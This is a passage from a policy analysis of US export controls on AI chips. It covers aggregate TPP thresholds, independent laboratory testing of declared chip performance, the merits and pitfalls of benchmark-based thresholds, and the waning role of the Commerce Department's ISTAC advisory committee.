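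The GB300s are behind on everything except 4-bit arithmetic, which determines their TPP. They may still train a model faster, because peak figures leave out utilisation, the share of its peak that a chip sustains. Training DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token. It used 2.8 million chip-hours, which works out to about 330 TFLOP/s per H800. NVIDIA reported 1,648 TFLOP/s per GB300 on the same model in 2026. At those rates, 758 H800s sustain 250 PFLOP/s and 200 GB300s sustain 330 PFLOP/s, although the two clusters have the same TPP. The comparison favours the GB300, which had two more years of software development and faster links than the H800.

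Networks can matter more than the choice of chip. For example, 94 servers with eight H100s each might train a model with 70 billion parameters on four million tokens per step. If each chip sustains 400 TFLOP/s, the arithmetic for a step takes 5.6 seconds. Each server then has to send about 280 GB of corrections and updated parameters. This takes 0.7 seconds over a fast cluster network, at 400 GB/s per server, and 22.4 seconds over ordinary 100-gigabit Ethernet, at 12.5 GB/s. A step therefore lasts 6.3 seconds on the cluster network and 28 seconds on Ethernet, so the same chips, with the same aggregate TPP, train the model more than four times as fast on the better network. Programmers can narrow the gap, for example by exchanging data less often.

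For many small jobs, separate groups of chips do more work than one large cluster. In the June 2026 round of MLPerf Training, 8,192 GB300s trained DeepSeek-V3 less than 14 times as fast as 256 did. The same chips divided into 32 groups of 256 could finish 32 runs in the time the single cluster needs for 14. A laboratory that wants one large model as soon as possible prefers the single cluster, but a laboratory testing many ideas may prefer the groups.

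The sum also leaves out how long the chips are used. A company that rents 758 H100s for a year gets 6.6 million chip-hours and stays below the threshold. One that rents 10,000 H100s for two weeks gets 3.4 million chip-hours, about half as many, but has more than 13 times the permitted capacity. Higher capacity does produce results sooner, which may matter more to a military planner or a laboratory racing its competitors than the total number of chip-hours.

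### The case for a simple sum

Like the other control formulas, aggregate TPP does not depend on software, and officials can check it against invoices and data sheets. A discount for slow networks, like the one in CTP, would bring back arguments about which links count, and a customer could replace the network after the sale. The upper limit is a reasonable measure for a government worried about what a buyer might do later.

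A sum is also hard to lower by rearranging the hardware. Under APP, by contrast, SGI could add nodes to its Altix without raising the rating. Aggregate TPP stays the same however an operator divides its chips among servers and racks, as long as the rule counts them all together. The rule is therefore weakest in defining what to count together, such as which sites are linked and which customers belong together.

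Measuring use over time would reflect the work a customer gets better than adding up the TPP of the chips. Cloud companies already bill by the hour, so BIS could set a limit in TPP-hours for rented computing and require operators to report each customer's use. This would restrict a customer who rents just under 12,000,000 TPP for years, but allow a short rental above that level if the total stayed within the TPP-hour limit. Exports would still need the summed TPP, because an exporter has to decide whether it needs a licence before the data centre starts running.

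## Testing declared figures and the case for measured thresholds

Every control on chips or data centres depends on performance figures that normally come from the chip's manufacturer. Since January 2026, the United States has also required an independent laboratory to test some chips before export to China.

### How a manufacturer arrives at a figure

Manufacturers calculate these figures from the chip's design. AMD's MI325X has 304 compute units, each of which performs 2,048 operations per clock tick at 16 bits, and its advertised top clock rate is 2.1 billion ticks per second:

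304 × 2,048 × 2.1 billion = 1,307 trillion operations per second, or 1,307 TFLOP/s.

The rate is 1,307.4 TFLOP/s to one decimal place, and multiplying it by 16 gives a TPP of 20,918. Memory bandwidth can be calculated similarly. NVIDIA's H200 has six memory stacks, each with 1,024 data wires, each of which carries about 6.25 billion bits per second. The total bandwidth is therefore about 6 × 1,024 × 6.25 ÷ 8 = 4,800 GB/s.

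An official can repeat both calculations from technical documents, but small differences matter close to a limit. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, a guide from an infrastructure vendor, gives the MI325X a TPP of 20,800 because it starts from a rounded 1,300 TFLOP/s. Based on the unrounded figure, AMD would reach the 21,000 limit for case-by-case review by raising the clock rate by about 0.4%.

Repeating the arithmetic can also expose mistakes. In its export compliance sheet for server processors, AMD lists the eight-core EPYC 7262 at 1.0291 WT, the same as the 64-core EPYC 7702. The APP formula gives about 0.13 WT for eight such cores, so AMD has probably put some values in the wrong rows. The error is harmless because all these processors are far below the threshold of 70 WT. But AMD provides the figures without any warranty and warns that firmware upgrades, among other things, can make them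 inaccurate.

This kind of check confirms only that the result follows from the declared inputs. To find out whether a chip really has 304 compute units and runs at 2.1 GHz, someone has to examine the chip.

### The laboratory test

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made testing a condition of the January policy, under which officials consider some exports to China and Macau case by case. A qualified laboratory must review every shipment, but it may choose a representative sample to test. It must confirm that four quantities are "at or below" the figures in the licence application: TPP, total DRAM bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and the amount of memory in the chip's package. The exporter must send the laboratory's certificate to BIS before the chips leave the country.

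The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and do the testing there. No company from Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, may control it. The laboratory may not own a stake in any party to the sale or gain anything from the export except its testing fees.

These conditions do not remove every conflict of interest. The exporter chooses the laboratory, so a laboratory that often finds problems may lose customers. BIS can revoke a laboratory's qualification at any time and for any reason, which gives it some leverage. After a revocation, every exporter that uses the laboratory loses access to case-by-case review until it tells BIS it has chosen another. BIS also plans to check exporters' statements routinely, by whatever methods it considers appropriate.

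The rule does not set a test procedure, a margin of error or a sample size. Testing a few chips is enough if all the chips in a shipment are identical. But if 1% of a large shipment consists of more powerful chips under a false label, a random sample of 50 has only a 39% chance of including at least one of them, while a sample of 300 has a 95% chance.

When it announced the policy, the Bureau of Industry and Security said testing would verify the products' "performance and security". But the regulation mentions only technical capabilities and functions, so a laboratory can apparently issue the certificate without looking for security flaws.

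Testing in the United States also brings in money. *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports of Certain Advanced* (Flanagan, Strosnider and colleagues, 2026), by lawyers at Covington & Burling, notes that foreign-made chips would presumably incur a 25% import tariff when they arrive for testing. *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, in Nvidia's annual report of February 2026, confirms that this applies to its H200 licence. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips* calls the arrangement an "ingenious, but legally dubious" way to collect the 25% fee that President Trump had announced for such sales. An import tariff is convenient because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The wish to collect the fee could explain why the testing must take place in the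 United States, but not why BIS requires independent laboratories to confirm four quantities.

### Testing in practice

In *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), the law firm Morgan Lewis called testing a new practical hurdle. It advised exporters to find a laboratory early, allow extra time and money, and perhaps hold trial sessions.

The US government granted NVIDIA a licence for small amounts of H200s in February. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips to* (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that there had been "minimal exports" of the chip to China. Flanagan and colleagues cite reports that the Chinese government would itself block most H200 imports, with exceptions for users such as research institutions, so the slow start is not evidence that laboratories held up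 exports.

Sales then rose sharply. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that in the quarter that ended on 25 October, NVIDIA sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from the Hopper family, which includes the H200 and the H20. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips. Some may have been H20s, which NVIDIA could sell under earlier licences, but if most were H200s, laboratories must have cleared shipments on a large scale. In November NVIDIA said it had stopped shipping these products to China and gave no reason.

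Outsiders cannot easily judge how strict the tests were, because certificates go to BIS, US law generally keeps licence applications confidential, and no laboratory appears to have published its results.

### Measuring the four quantities

A laboratory can measure a chip's arithmetic speed by timing the multiplication of two large matrices. If each matrix has 8,192 rows and columns, the multiplication takes about 1.1 trillion operations. If an H200 finishes in 1.53 milliseconds at 16 bits, it performs 720 TFLOP/s, and multiplying that by the bit length, 16, gives a measured equivalent of TPP of 11,520. The laboratory repeats the test at every other precision the chip supports and keeps the highest result. It must prevent the chip from skipping zeros, because TPP excludes gains from sparsity.

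Even the numbers in the matrices affect the measured speed. The engineer Horace He reported in 2024 that an A100 reached about 288 TFLOP/s when the matrices held small whole numbers but only 257 with random values. Random values make more of the chip's circuits switch on and off, which uses more power, so the chip slows down to stay within its power limit.

To test memory bandwidth, the laboratory can time the chip copying a large block of data. Copying 10 GB moves 20 GB, because the chip reads and writes every byte. An H200 running at its declared 4,800 GB/s would take 4.17 milliseconds. The block must be much larger than the chip's cache, a small, fast store on the processor. Otherwise much of the data never reaches the DRAM, and the measured speed can exceed the real DRAM bandwidth.

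Interconnect bandwidth is harder to measure because BIS defines it as the total over all the chip's inputs and outputs. The H200's links to other chips carry 900 GB/s, and its PCI connection to the server's main processor carries another 128 GB/s, for a total of 1,028 GB/s. The laboratory has to send data over every connection at once, in both directions. A common test that measures only the links between two chips would miss the PCI connection.

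The laboratory can measure usable memory by writing a different value to every address and then reading all of them back, but usable memory can be less than installed memory. The H200's six memory stacks hold 24 GB each, or 144 GB in total, and NVIDIA makes only 141 GB available to users. BIS does not define capacity in its notes to the rule, so a test of usable memory would confirm a declared 141 GB, while a physical inspection could find 144 GB.

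Counters inside the chip could help with several of these tests. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, citing a RAND analysis, notes that the H100 already counts floating-point operations, memory accesses and the traffic on its links. A laboratory could use these counts to check whether a program did all the arithmetic it was supposed to. But engineers designed the counters for debugging, and users reach them through firmware. Ansari considers them weak protection against a determined adversary.

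Published measurements are usually well below the specifications:

| Chip and quantity | Specification | Measured | Share of specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit arithmetic (TFLOP/s) | 989 | 720 | 73% |
| H100, 8-bit arithmetic (TFLOP/s) | 1,979 | 1,280 | 65% |
| MI300X, 16-bit arithmetic (TFLOP/s) | 1,307 | 620 | 47% |
| MI300X, 8-bit arithmetic (TFLOP/s) | 2,615 | 990 | 38% |
| A100, 16-bit arithmetic, random values (TFLOP/s) | 312 | 257 | 82% |
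| MI300X, memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 5,300 | 4,200 | 79% |
| A100, links between chips (GB/s) | 600 | 520 | 87% |

The H100 and MI300X arithmetic results come from SemiAnalysis's December 2024 tests, and the A100 arithmetic result comes from He. The MI300X memory figure is the speed that AMD tells operators to expect when they test a new server. The link figure is typical of results that A100 owners have published from NVIDIA's own test program. Measured memory and link speeds come fairly close to their specifications, while arithmetic speed depends much more on software and power limits.

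### Why a test can refute a figure but not prove it

A declared maximum is a claim that the chip can never run faster. One valid measurement above the maximum refutes the claim, but after a measurement below it, the true maximum could still be higher than declared. If a laboratory measures 4,300 GB/s on an H200, the chip's real limit could be the declared 4,800 GB/s or 5,500 GB/s.

The gaps in the table show how much performance a simple test could miss. If a chip reaches 73% of its peak, like the H100, and has a declared TPP of 15,824, its test result would exceed the declared figure only when its true TPP was above about 21,700. The chip could therefore pass the test with a true TPP above the 21,000 limit for case-by-case review. At the MI300X's 47%, the true figure could be more than twice the declared one.

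The laboratory can reduce this uncertainty by running the chip at a low clock rate, so that it stays within its power limit, and keeping all the numbers in the processor's registers, so that memory does not slow it down. At 1 GHz, the H100's design allows 541 TFLOP/s at 16 bits. A result of 530 TFLOP/s would establish the number of operations per tick to within about 2%, and the laboratory could multiply that number by the top clock rate to estimate the chip's theoretical peak.

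The choice of clock rate can still cause a dispute. NVIDIA's documentation for the H100 uses 1.83 GHz when most of the matrix circuits are in use but 1.98 GHz for ordinary arithmetic. At the higher rate, the H100's TPP would be about 17,100, or 8% above the declared figure. BIS's technical notes settle this by using the highest rate in the manufacturer's brochure, but a laboratory that relies on the brochure is not testing the chip itself.

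A seller can also limit a chip through settings that someone later changes. In 2021 NVIDIA released the RTX 3060, a gaming card that detected mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum and halved the mining speed. Weeks later NVIDIA accidentally removed the limit for some users by publishing a test version of its driver, the software that controls the card. A laboratory testing mining speed before then would have measured half of what the hardware could do.

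Memory speed also depends partly on settings. The American company Micron, which has supplied memory for the H200, rates its stacks at more than 9.2 billion bits per second per wire. Six stacks at that speed would provide about 7,070 GB/s, above the January limit of 6,500. The H200's processor may not be able to use memory that fast. To find out, a laboratory would need the manufacturer's confidential design data, because measuring the chip at its factory settings would not show whether it can.

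The wording of the rule adds another difficulty, because BIS requires the laboratory both to find the four quantities "at or below" the declared figures and to certify that the declared capabilities are accurate. A result of 73% clearly meets the first requirement, but whether it meets the second depends on how the laboratory interprets a theoretical maximum.

Understated performance is not a major risk for the H200. NVIDIA sells the same chip to American customers, who would quickly notice and publicise any extra speed, and NVIDIA itself has a strong incentive to advertise it. BIS's requirement that eligible chips already be on sale in the United States therefore protects against understatement at least as well as the laboratory test. The test is more useful for catching false labels and chips modified for a particular customer.

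### Could a benchmark set the threshold?

If laboratories are going to run tests anyway, BIS could base the threshold on a measured score instead of theoretical figures. The main advantage is that a benchmark reflects the speed a customer gets. The MI300X was slower than the H100 in SemiAnalysis's 16-bit test despite its higher TPP, while the H20 did better in the SGLang tests than expected from its TPP.

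A benchmark would also work better for designs that the formulas miss, such as chips without multipliers or chips that keep a model in SRAM, because testers can still measure their speed in tokens per second.

The most serious problem is that software can improve after export. With gains as large as the GB300's in MLPerf, a chip exported legally could exceed the limit within months. BIS would then have to ignore the improvement or change the status of chips already in use abroad. Buyers can also improve the software themselves. When DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s, its engineers reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processor cores for communication and wrote their own software to manage the traffic. An exporter's benchmark score would not have reflected the performance DeepSeek could get from the chips.

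Someone would also have to choose the workload, and that choice can determine which chip scores higher. The H20, for example, can beat the H100 at generating text for one user but not for hundreds at once. Any workload will eventually become outdated. MLCommons replaces MLPerf tests every few years or sooner, while a change to an international control list requires the agreement of 42 governments. BIS would have to either keep an old test, and regulate chips by their speed on models that nobody used any more, or replace the test so often that exporters could not plan.

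Manufacturers would also learn a chip's legal status later under a benchmark threshold. They fix a chip's main features years before they sell it, and with a formula they can calculate its status at that stage. A benchmark score requires a working chip and working software. Most distributors could not tune a language model themselves, so they would have to rely on someone else's score.

The test conditions could decide whether a chip is controlled. The A100's official TPP is 4,992, just above the 4,800 threshold. He's measurements correspond to 4,608 with whole numbers and 4,112 with random values, both below the threshold. A threshold for measured performance would need to be lower, but if BIS set it at 4,500, the A100 would be controlled if tested with whole numbers and not if tested with random values.

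### The incentive to score low

Companies that enter the TOP500 or MLPerf want high scores, so reviewers look for exaggeration. An export threshold reverses this incentive, because an exporter can sell a chip to more customers if it scores below the threshold.

Scoring low on a benchmark is much easier than scoring high. An exporter could use old software, choose small matrices or cool the chip poorly without falsifying anything. Reviewers can show that an entrant broke a rule to gain speed, but they would find it difficult to show that a company could have tried harder. A dishonest manufacturer could go further and program the chip to slow down when it recognises the official test, as the RTX 3060 did when it detected Ethereum mining.

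Testing by independent laboratories would reduce the exporter's control over the test. But the laboratories would usually need the manufacturer's software and advice to get good results from a new chip, and they would have little commercial reason to spend months improving a score. BIS could offer a reward for the highest score anyone achieves, though this would make a chip's legal status unpredictable.

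TPP partly avoids this problem because it uses the highest figure in the manufacturer's sales literature. A manufacturer that understated its chip's performance to BIS would also have to understate it to customers, and would lose sales to competitors. This is less of a safeguard for a chip sold only in China, where customers may prefer understated figures if they can then buy the chip legally.

### Combining formulas and benchmarks

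The January policy already combines the two approaches to a small extent, since formulas and specifications determine how officials review an application, and measurements are used to check the declared figures. Benchmarks could also help BIS choose the threshold. The weights in APP, which were based on measurements, are a precedent, but BIS has not changed them since 2006, so those measurements are now twenty years old.

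A regular review would keep such measurements current. For example, DeepSeek's training of V3 on H800s sustained about 21 TFLOP/s for every 1,000 points of TPP, while NVIDIA's 2026 result for the GB300 on the same model was about 27. Each point of TPP therefore now yields roughly 30% more training. To allow the same amount of training as before, BIS would have to lower a threshold of 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to about 9,100,000. The two results differ in software and network as well as in the chip, so officials would need many more tests before making such a change. Exporters would still need only a data sheet to apply the new threshold.

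Regulators could also use benchmarks to add chips to the control but never to remove them. BIS would control any chip above the formula's threshold, and could add a chip below it if someone had measured unexpectedly high performance. Exporters would gain nothing by scoring low on their own tests, because a low score could not exempt a chip. The rule would also reflect the fact that a high test result is much stronger evidence than a low one. The drawback is that manufacturers might stop publishing results for chips near the threshold, leaving officials and buyers with less information. BIS could avoid depending on those results by buying the chips and paying a laboratory to tune and test them.

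## How advisory committees discuss benchmarks and shape the formulas

Officials can learn what a formula misses by testing chips, or by asking the engineers who design and use them. The Commerce Department consults such engineers through technical advisory committees. ISTAC, the committee for computing, developed the APP formula, and BIS says it also consulted its committees on the formula for AI chips. Since 2025 BIS has talked with industry much less, and by late November 2026 ISTAC was no longer on the bureau's list of committees.

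### Who sits on ISTAC

ISTAC advises but cannot make rules. Its legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which replaced most of a 1979 law. The Federal Advisory Committee Act, which governs how US agencies take advice from outside groups, requires the committee to meet in public unless an exemption applies.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee Charter* (2025) allows the Commerce Department to consult the committee (ISTAC) on technical specifications, licensing procedures, new regulations, foreign suppliers' products, and changes to US and international control lists. ISTAC covers electronics, computers, telecommunications and information security, so its field includes the control list entries for both AI chips and computers.

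ISTAC may have up to 60 members. The Secretary of Commerce appoints them and can dismiss them at any time. Under BIS regulations, the department chooses the government members from agencies with an interest in the subject. The other members come from companies and universities. In a recruitment notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) said it looks for firms whose products it controls or may control, and tries to balance large and small ones. Members must be US citizens and hold a Secret security clearance. They may not be registered foreign agents or represent a company that a foreign government controls. Industry members must leave after four consecutive years.

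The government does not pay ISTAC's members or cover their travel expenses. It spends about $53,000 a year on the committee, including 30% of one employee's time. If ISTAC had 60 members and each attended four two-day meetings a year, they would contribute 480 days, about as much as two full-time employees. Their employers pay for that time, so a company needs a reason to take part.

The charter treats members from outside the government as representatives who speak for a company or an industry. If they were temporary government employees instead, federal conflict-of-interest law would restrict them from advising on matters that affect their own companies. The committee therefore includes commercial interests by design, and officials are supposed to allow for those interests when they weigh its advice.

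A BIS employee must approve each of the committee's meetings and agendas and attend throughout. The employee can end a meeting if he or she thinks that is in the public interest. The members elect the chair, although the Secretary and the head of BIS may suggest candidates.

### From a working group to an international list

Small groups of members do much of the work between meetings, drafting proposals or commenting on them. These groups report to the full committee and may not advise BIS directly. The full committee reports to the head of BIS through the Assistant Secretary for Export Administration. Other departments can hear the advice early because their officials may sit on the committee. If the government adopts a proposal for an international list, its delegation takes the proposal to the Wassenaar Arrangement, where experts from the member states negotiate the wording before the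 annual plenary in December.

An idea discussed in an advisory committee takes a long time to become a US rule. ISTAC put "Wassenaar Proposal Ideas for 2025" on its agenda in July 2024, so Wassenaar members could have adopted one of those ideas in December 2025 at the earliest. BIS then has to write the change into US rules, which took 15 months for the December 2021 Wassenaar decision that led to the present APP threshold. At the same pace, an idea from July 2024 would reach exporters in March 2027, 32 months later. NVIDIA took slightly longer than that, about three years, to go from the H100 to the GB300.

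### The making of APP

The APP formula went through this entire process. ISTAC developed it to replace CTP from measures the industry already used, chiefly the peak 64-bit rates that manufacturers routinely published.

ISTAC also supported the formula's adoption abroad. The United States and Japan proposed it to Wassenaar in 2005, and the members accepted it unanimously that December. Any of them, including Russia, could have blocked it. Japan proposed the formula even though the weights in APP count against vector supercomputers, and the Japanese company NEC was a leading maker of them. This suggests that Japan was not only trying to protect its manufacturers.

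The United States began to use APP on 24 April 2006. ISTAC prepared the first drafts of a guide to the calculation and recommended that the department publish it. The Bureau of Industry and Security did so in December. Exporters therefore had no official guide for about eight months, compared with about three months after the CTP formula was introduced in 1991. The drafters of the APP guide kept many of CTP's explanatory notes so that exporters could go on applying familiar rules. They based the worked examples on public information about real machines from companies such as Cray and Dell.

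A committee that drafts a guide gains influence over how a formula works in practice. The guide names Ethernet and InfiniBand among the networks whose processors exporters may leave out of the sum, but the legal text does not. This benefited companies that sold clusters with such networks. Exporters had already applied the exclusion this way under CTP, so it was not a new concession, and BIS approved the final text. Even so, the guide's wording on this practical question mattered more for large clusters than the choice of weights did.

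APP was also an easier case than AI chips. All Wassenaar members already controlled computers by a performance formula, and that formula had clearly stopped working. ISTAC only had to offer a better measure of something that governments had already agreed to control, so nobody had to persuade about 40 governments to restrict a new class of product that their own companies wanted to sell.

### The July 2024 session on benchmarks

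ISTAC met on 24 July 2024 at Commerce Department headquarters in Washington, nine months after BIS published the TPP formula. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee; Notice of Partially Closed Meeting* (2024) lists an industry presentation called "HPC & AI Benchmarks" (HPC stands for high-performance computing) as the last item of the open session, directly after ideas for Wassenaar. Anyone could attend in person while seats lasted, or listen by telephone.

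The notice shows only that BIS approved benchmarks as a topic for the committee that advises it on control formulas. The presentation's title does not show whether the speaker discussed HPL, MLPerf or another test, or suggested using any of them in export controls. Its place on the agenda does not show that it was related to the Wassenaar proposals. BIS said it would post the meeting's public materials on the committees' website within 30 days, but no slides, minutes or presenter's name appear to be public.

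The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee* (2020) shows that ISTAC's old home page had headings for public presentations and a list of members, as well as a password-protected area. Minutes are missing for more than the July meeting. The bureau's *TAC Meeting Schedule* for spring 2025 links to minutes for two other committees but only to a notice for ISTAC.

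The open session of the next meeting, on 30 and 31 October 2024, had no item on benchmarks. The Bureau of Industry and Security scheduled talks on a new encryption standard, foreign attempts to target American industry, and oscilloscopes, as well as a summary of ISTAC's Wassenaar proposals for 2025. That summary does not appear to be public either, so outsiders cannot tell whether ISTAC proposed any change to APP or an international version of TPP.

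### Consultation on the AI chip formula

AI chips were on ISTAC's agenda about 33 months before the government controlled them. The open session of January 2020 included an industry presentation called "AI Chips" and an item on the government's programme for AI standards, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee; Notice of Partially Closed Meeting* (2020). BIS published the first version of entry 3A090, the control on AI chips, in October 2022.

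After that rule, companies complained that the government had consulted industry too little. BIS replied in October 2023 that it had consulted its technical advisory committees, and that it had since worked with them "extensively" on the parameters in 3A090. Both accounts can be true, because members must keep the committee's internal deliberations confidential. BIS could discuss a draft with a few dozen people while the rest of the industry heard nothing. Until the rule was in force, a company without a seat had no way to point out that the rule left "operations" undefined.

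The public agendas show little of this work. For a meeting in May 2023, between the two versions of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security scheduled an industry presentation on the Chinese military's access to AI hardware. It also scheduled a presentation on the energy-density threshold for rechargeable batteries, which, like the chip thresholds, has to separate ordinary products from sensitive ones. Any discussion of drafts for 3A090 would have belonged in the closed session the next day.

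BIS's 2023 changes give some indirect evidence of what the consultation achieved. Engineers who work with data sheets every day could easily have suggested the clearer definition of operations. But the revision also brought under control the A800 and H800, which NVIDIA had designed for the Chinese market, and industry members seeking profit are unlikely to have pushed for that. It is more likely that BIS took advice on how to measure a chip and decided for itself which chips to control. Outsiders cannot confirm this without the committee's recommendations.

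The government did not consult this way on every later measure. The chip industry complained that it had no formal say in the AI Diffusion Rule, and companies had no opportunity to comment on how to calculate the bandwidth limits in the 2025 letter on the H20.

### Shorter public sessions

Jeffrey Kessler, who took over BIS in early 2025, urged officials at a closed meeting in March to limit their conversations with industry, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US to Shun Export Control Dialogues, Seek 'Massive' Increase in China Penalties* (2025). The time BIS set aside for the public at ISTAC's meetings shrank quickly. The table gives the scheduled hours of three two-day meetings.

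| Meeting | Open session | Closed sessions | Open share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 3 hours 30 minutes | 6 hours 45 minutes | 34% |
| April 2025 | 1 hour | 9 hours | 10% |
| August 2025 | 40 minutes | 8 hours 45 minutes | 7% |

The agenda in the August notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee* (2025), no longer named any topics. It listed only "open business discussions and/or industry presentations", so an engineer interested in benchmarks could not have known from it whether the session was worth joining.

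The August session was far shorter than 40 minutes. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Limiting Public Access to Advisory Committees, Sparking Industry Concerns* (2025) reported in September that the public parts of the last five committee meetings had each lasted less than a minute. BIS muted all callers and gave them no way to speak. ISTAC's August meeting was one of those five, according to the calendar in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Technical Advisory Committees (TAC)*. Under the meeting notice, members of the public could make statements if time permitted, and several former officials questioned whether muting them was consistent with the Federal Advisory Committee Act.

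Industry observers trace the change to another committee's meeting in June 2025, where a BIS employee said the bureau was working on stricter treatment of companies owned by Entity List members. BIS published such a rule in September. The open session gave companies more than three months to prepare, but it gave the same warning to anyone planning to evade the rule, which is a reason officials might dislike such sessions.

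Participants disagree about the value of the open sessions. Matthew Borman, a former senior BIS official with more than three decades at the agency, told Export Compliance Daily that the sessions brought in views from non-members, and that the only other regular channel was written comments on rules. Another former official recalled useful suggestions from two freight forwarders who had dialled in. Felice Laird, a compliance consultant, was more doubtful, because senior officials rarely attended and she could not tell whether BIS acted on what it heard. In June 2025 she had used an open session to urge BIS to replace the AI Diffusion Rule or formally revoke it. She received no answer, and BIS formally rescinded the rule 17 months later.

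BIS also cancelled two of the ISTAC meetings planned for 2025, in February and October. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), a law firm's review, attributes the bureau's reduced public engagement partly to staff turnover and a long government shutdown, which may explain the October cancellation. However, BIS cancelled another committee's meeting in December, after the shutdown had ended in mid-November. *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* (Timura and Toussaint, 2026) describes the reduced contact between BIS staff and industry as a feature of the new administration. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) still describes less engagement in November 2026, which the shutdown a year earlier cannot explain.

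### What happened to ISTAC in 2026

At the end of May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still listed ISTAC and five other committees on its web page. By 23 November, it listed only two committees and no upcoming meetings. One is the Emerging Technology Technical Advisory Committee, and the other is a new committee on deregulation and simplification. The new committee's page, *Deregulation and Simplification Technical Advisory Committee (DASTAC)*, shows "Coming soon" in place of the members' names.

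ISTAC's legal status is unclear. *Federal Advisory Committees*, a department-wide list from the Department of Commerce, still included ISTAC in early September and did not mark it as terminated, although it marked many others that way. ISTAC's charter runs until June 2027 unless the government ends it sooner, and there appears to be no public announcement that it has. BIS's 2025 calendar shows no ISTAC meeting after August. The web page is unreliable for 2026, because in May it omitted an Emerging Technology committee meeting that BIS had already announced for 2 June.

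Some of ISTAC's work could move to the Emerging Technology committee. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Emerging Technology Technical Advisory Committee Charter* (2026) lists advanced computing and AI among the areas of expertise that members should have. Members were due to discuss possible revisions to export control policies in a closed session at the June meeting, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) encouraged participants to name technologies that it does not control but should.

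Keeping TPP up to date is closer to ISTAC's task than to the Emerging Technology committee's. ISTAC's charter expressly covers technical specifications and the revision of existing entries, whereas the Emerging Technology committee looks five to ten years ahead for technologies that may need controls. The Emerging Technology committee also has at most 50 members to cover every field, from biotechnology to quantum computing, so fewer of them are likely to know how chips are benchmarked. To do all of the committee's work, members need a Top Secret clearance with access to intelligence material, or the Energy Department's equivalent. This requirement allows franker discussion of what foreign militaries do with computers, but it rules out many working engineers.

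The public will also learn less about the Emerging Technology committee's work than about ISTAC's, because Congress exempted the committee from the main rules on open meetings and public records. ISTAC's papers are, at least in principle, available for inspection unless an exemption applies.

### Who wrote the November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule on remote access to data centres, which sets a threshold of 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, in its own name. But its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's staff for security policy. Other departments often help draft export rules, but in its earlier documents on computing formulas, BIS presents itself as the author of its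 rules.

ISTAC's advice goes to the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), so people elsewhere in the government who write a rule receive it only if BIS passes it on. The press release does not mention consultation, though the people who wrote the rule may have taken technical advice from other sources. BIS issued the document as an interim final rule, which took effect on publication, with 60 days for comments afterwards.

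The rule has gaps that outside engineers and exporters tend to notice, such as whether to add several customers together and when networked sites count as linked. A committee that had seen the draft might have raised these questions before publication, but it might also have missed them. BIS says it consulted its committees before issuing the October 2022 chip rule, and that rule still had a similar gap, which BIS took a year to fix.

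The government had good reason to avoid a public consultation, because a Chinese company that learned of the threshold early could have signed contracts for more computing power before it took effect. But closed sessions with committee members who hold security clearances are meant for this situation.

### Expertise and self-interest

The best reason to have advisory committees is that important facts about chips are known mainly inside companies. An official can read a peak rate in a brochure, but an engineer at the manufacturer knows whether the next chip will gain most of its speed at 4 bits, and an engineer at a cloud company knows what share of the peak its customers reach. Officials need both kinds of information to keep the TPP formula's thresholds meaningful. The Commerce Department could hire more engineers instead, but their knowledge would become dated once they left the industry.

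The same people have money at stake. A company gains a great deal from a threshold slightly above its best-selling chip, and even more from one slightly below a rival's chip. Members also see drafts that their competitors do not. A chip designer who learned about a density limit a year early could plan a compliant product before anyone else. There is no public evidence that a member of ISTAC has done this. Confidentiality agreements forbid members to pass on what they learn, but members still know the draft limits when they return to work at their companies.

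Advice about where to put a threshold is riskier to rely on than advice about definitions, because it is harder to check. If a member proposes a definition, colleagues from rival firms can check it against their own products, and officials can repeat the arithmetic. Critics of APP, for example, could test the formula on any machine with a public data sheet. Threshold advice depends on guesses about what an adversary could do and what sales American companies would lose. The industry members also all have an interest in high thresholds, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be on a technical point.

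Closed sessions make both problems harder to judge. The law allows BIS to close a meeting to protect trade secrets, or when early disclosure would frustrate a planned government action. Both reasons are sound for a company's future chip designs or an unpublished threshold, but they are much weaker for a general talk on benchmarks, which BIS placed in the open session in July 2024. They also do not justify withholding slides that the public could see at that session.

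Members of Congress have proposed changing the balance. A 2026 bill, H.R. 8284, would establish export-control advisory committees by statute and make "technical parameters for export controls" one of their subjects. According to Congress Docket's summary of the bill, *Export control technical advisory committees*, one committee would cover computing, including semiconductors and AI. Security experts, industry and academics would have equal shares of the seats, and Congress would receive the minutes. In June, McCaul (2026), a Republican congressman from Texas, drafted an amendment with similar provisions. Equal shares would prevent industry from outvoting everyone else, and the minutes would let congressional staff see whether BIS had followed the advice. Neither proposal would have much effect on a rule that another department writes unless that department also had to consult the committee.

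### TPP outside the United States

Unlike APP, TPP began as a US-only measure. It is unclear from public US documents whether Wassenaar or any allied government has since adopted TPP-based controls. BIS still has its own entry, 3A090, but this is weak evidence either way, because an ally can add a formula to its national list without waiting for Wassenaar, and the United States could keep its entry even if several allies had equivalents.

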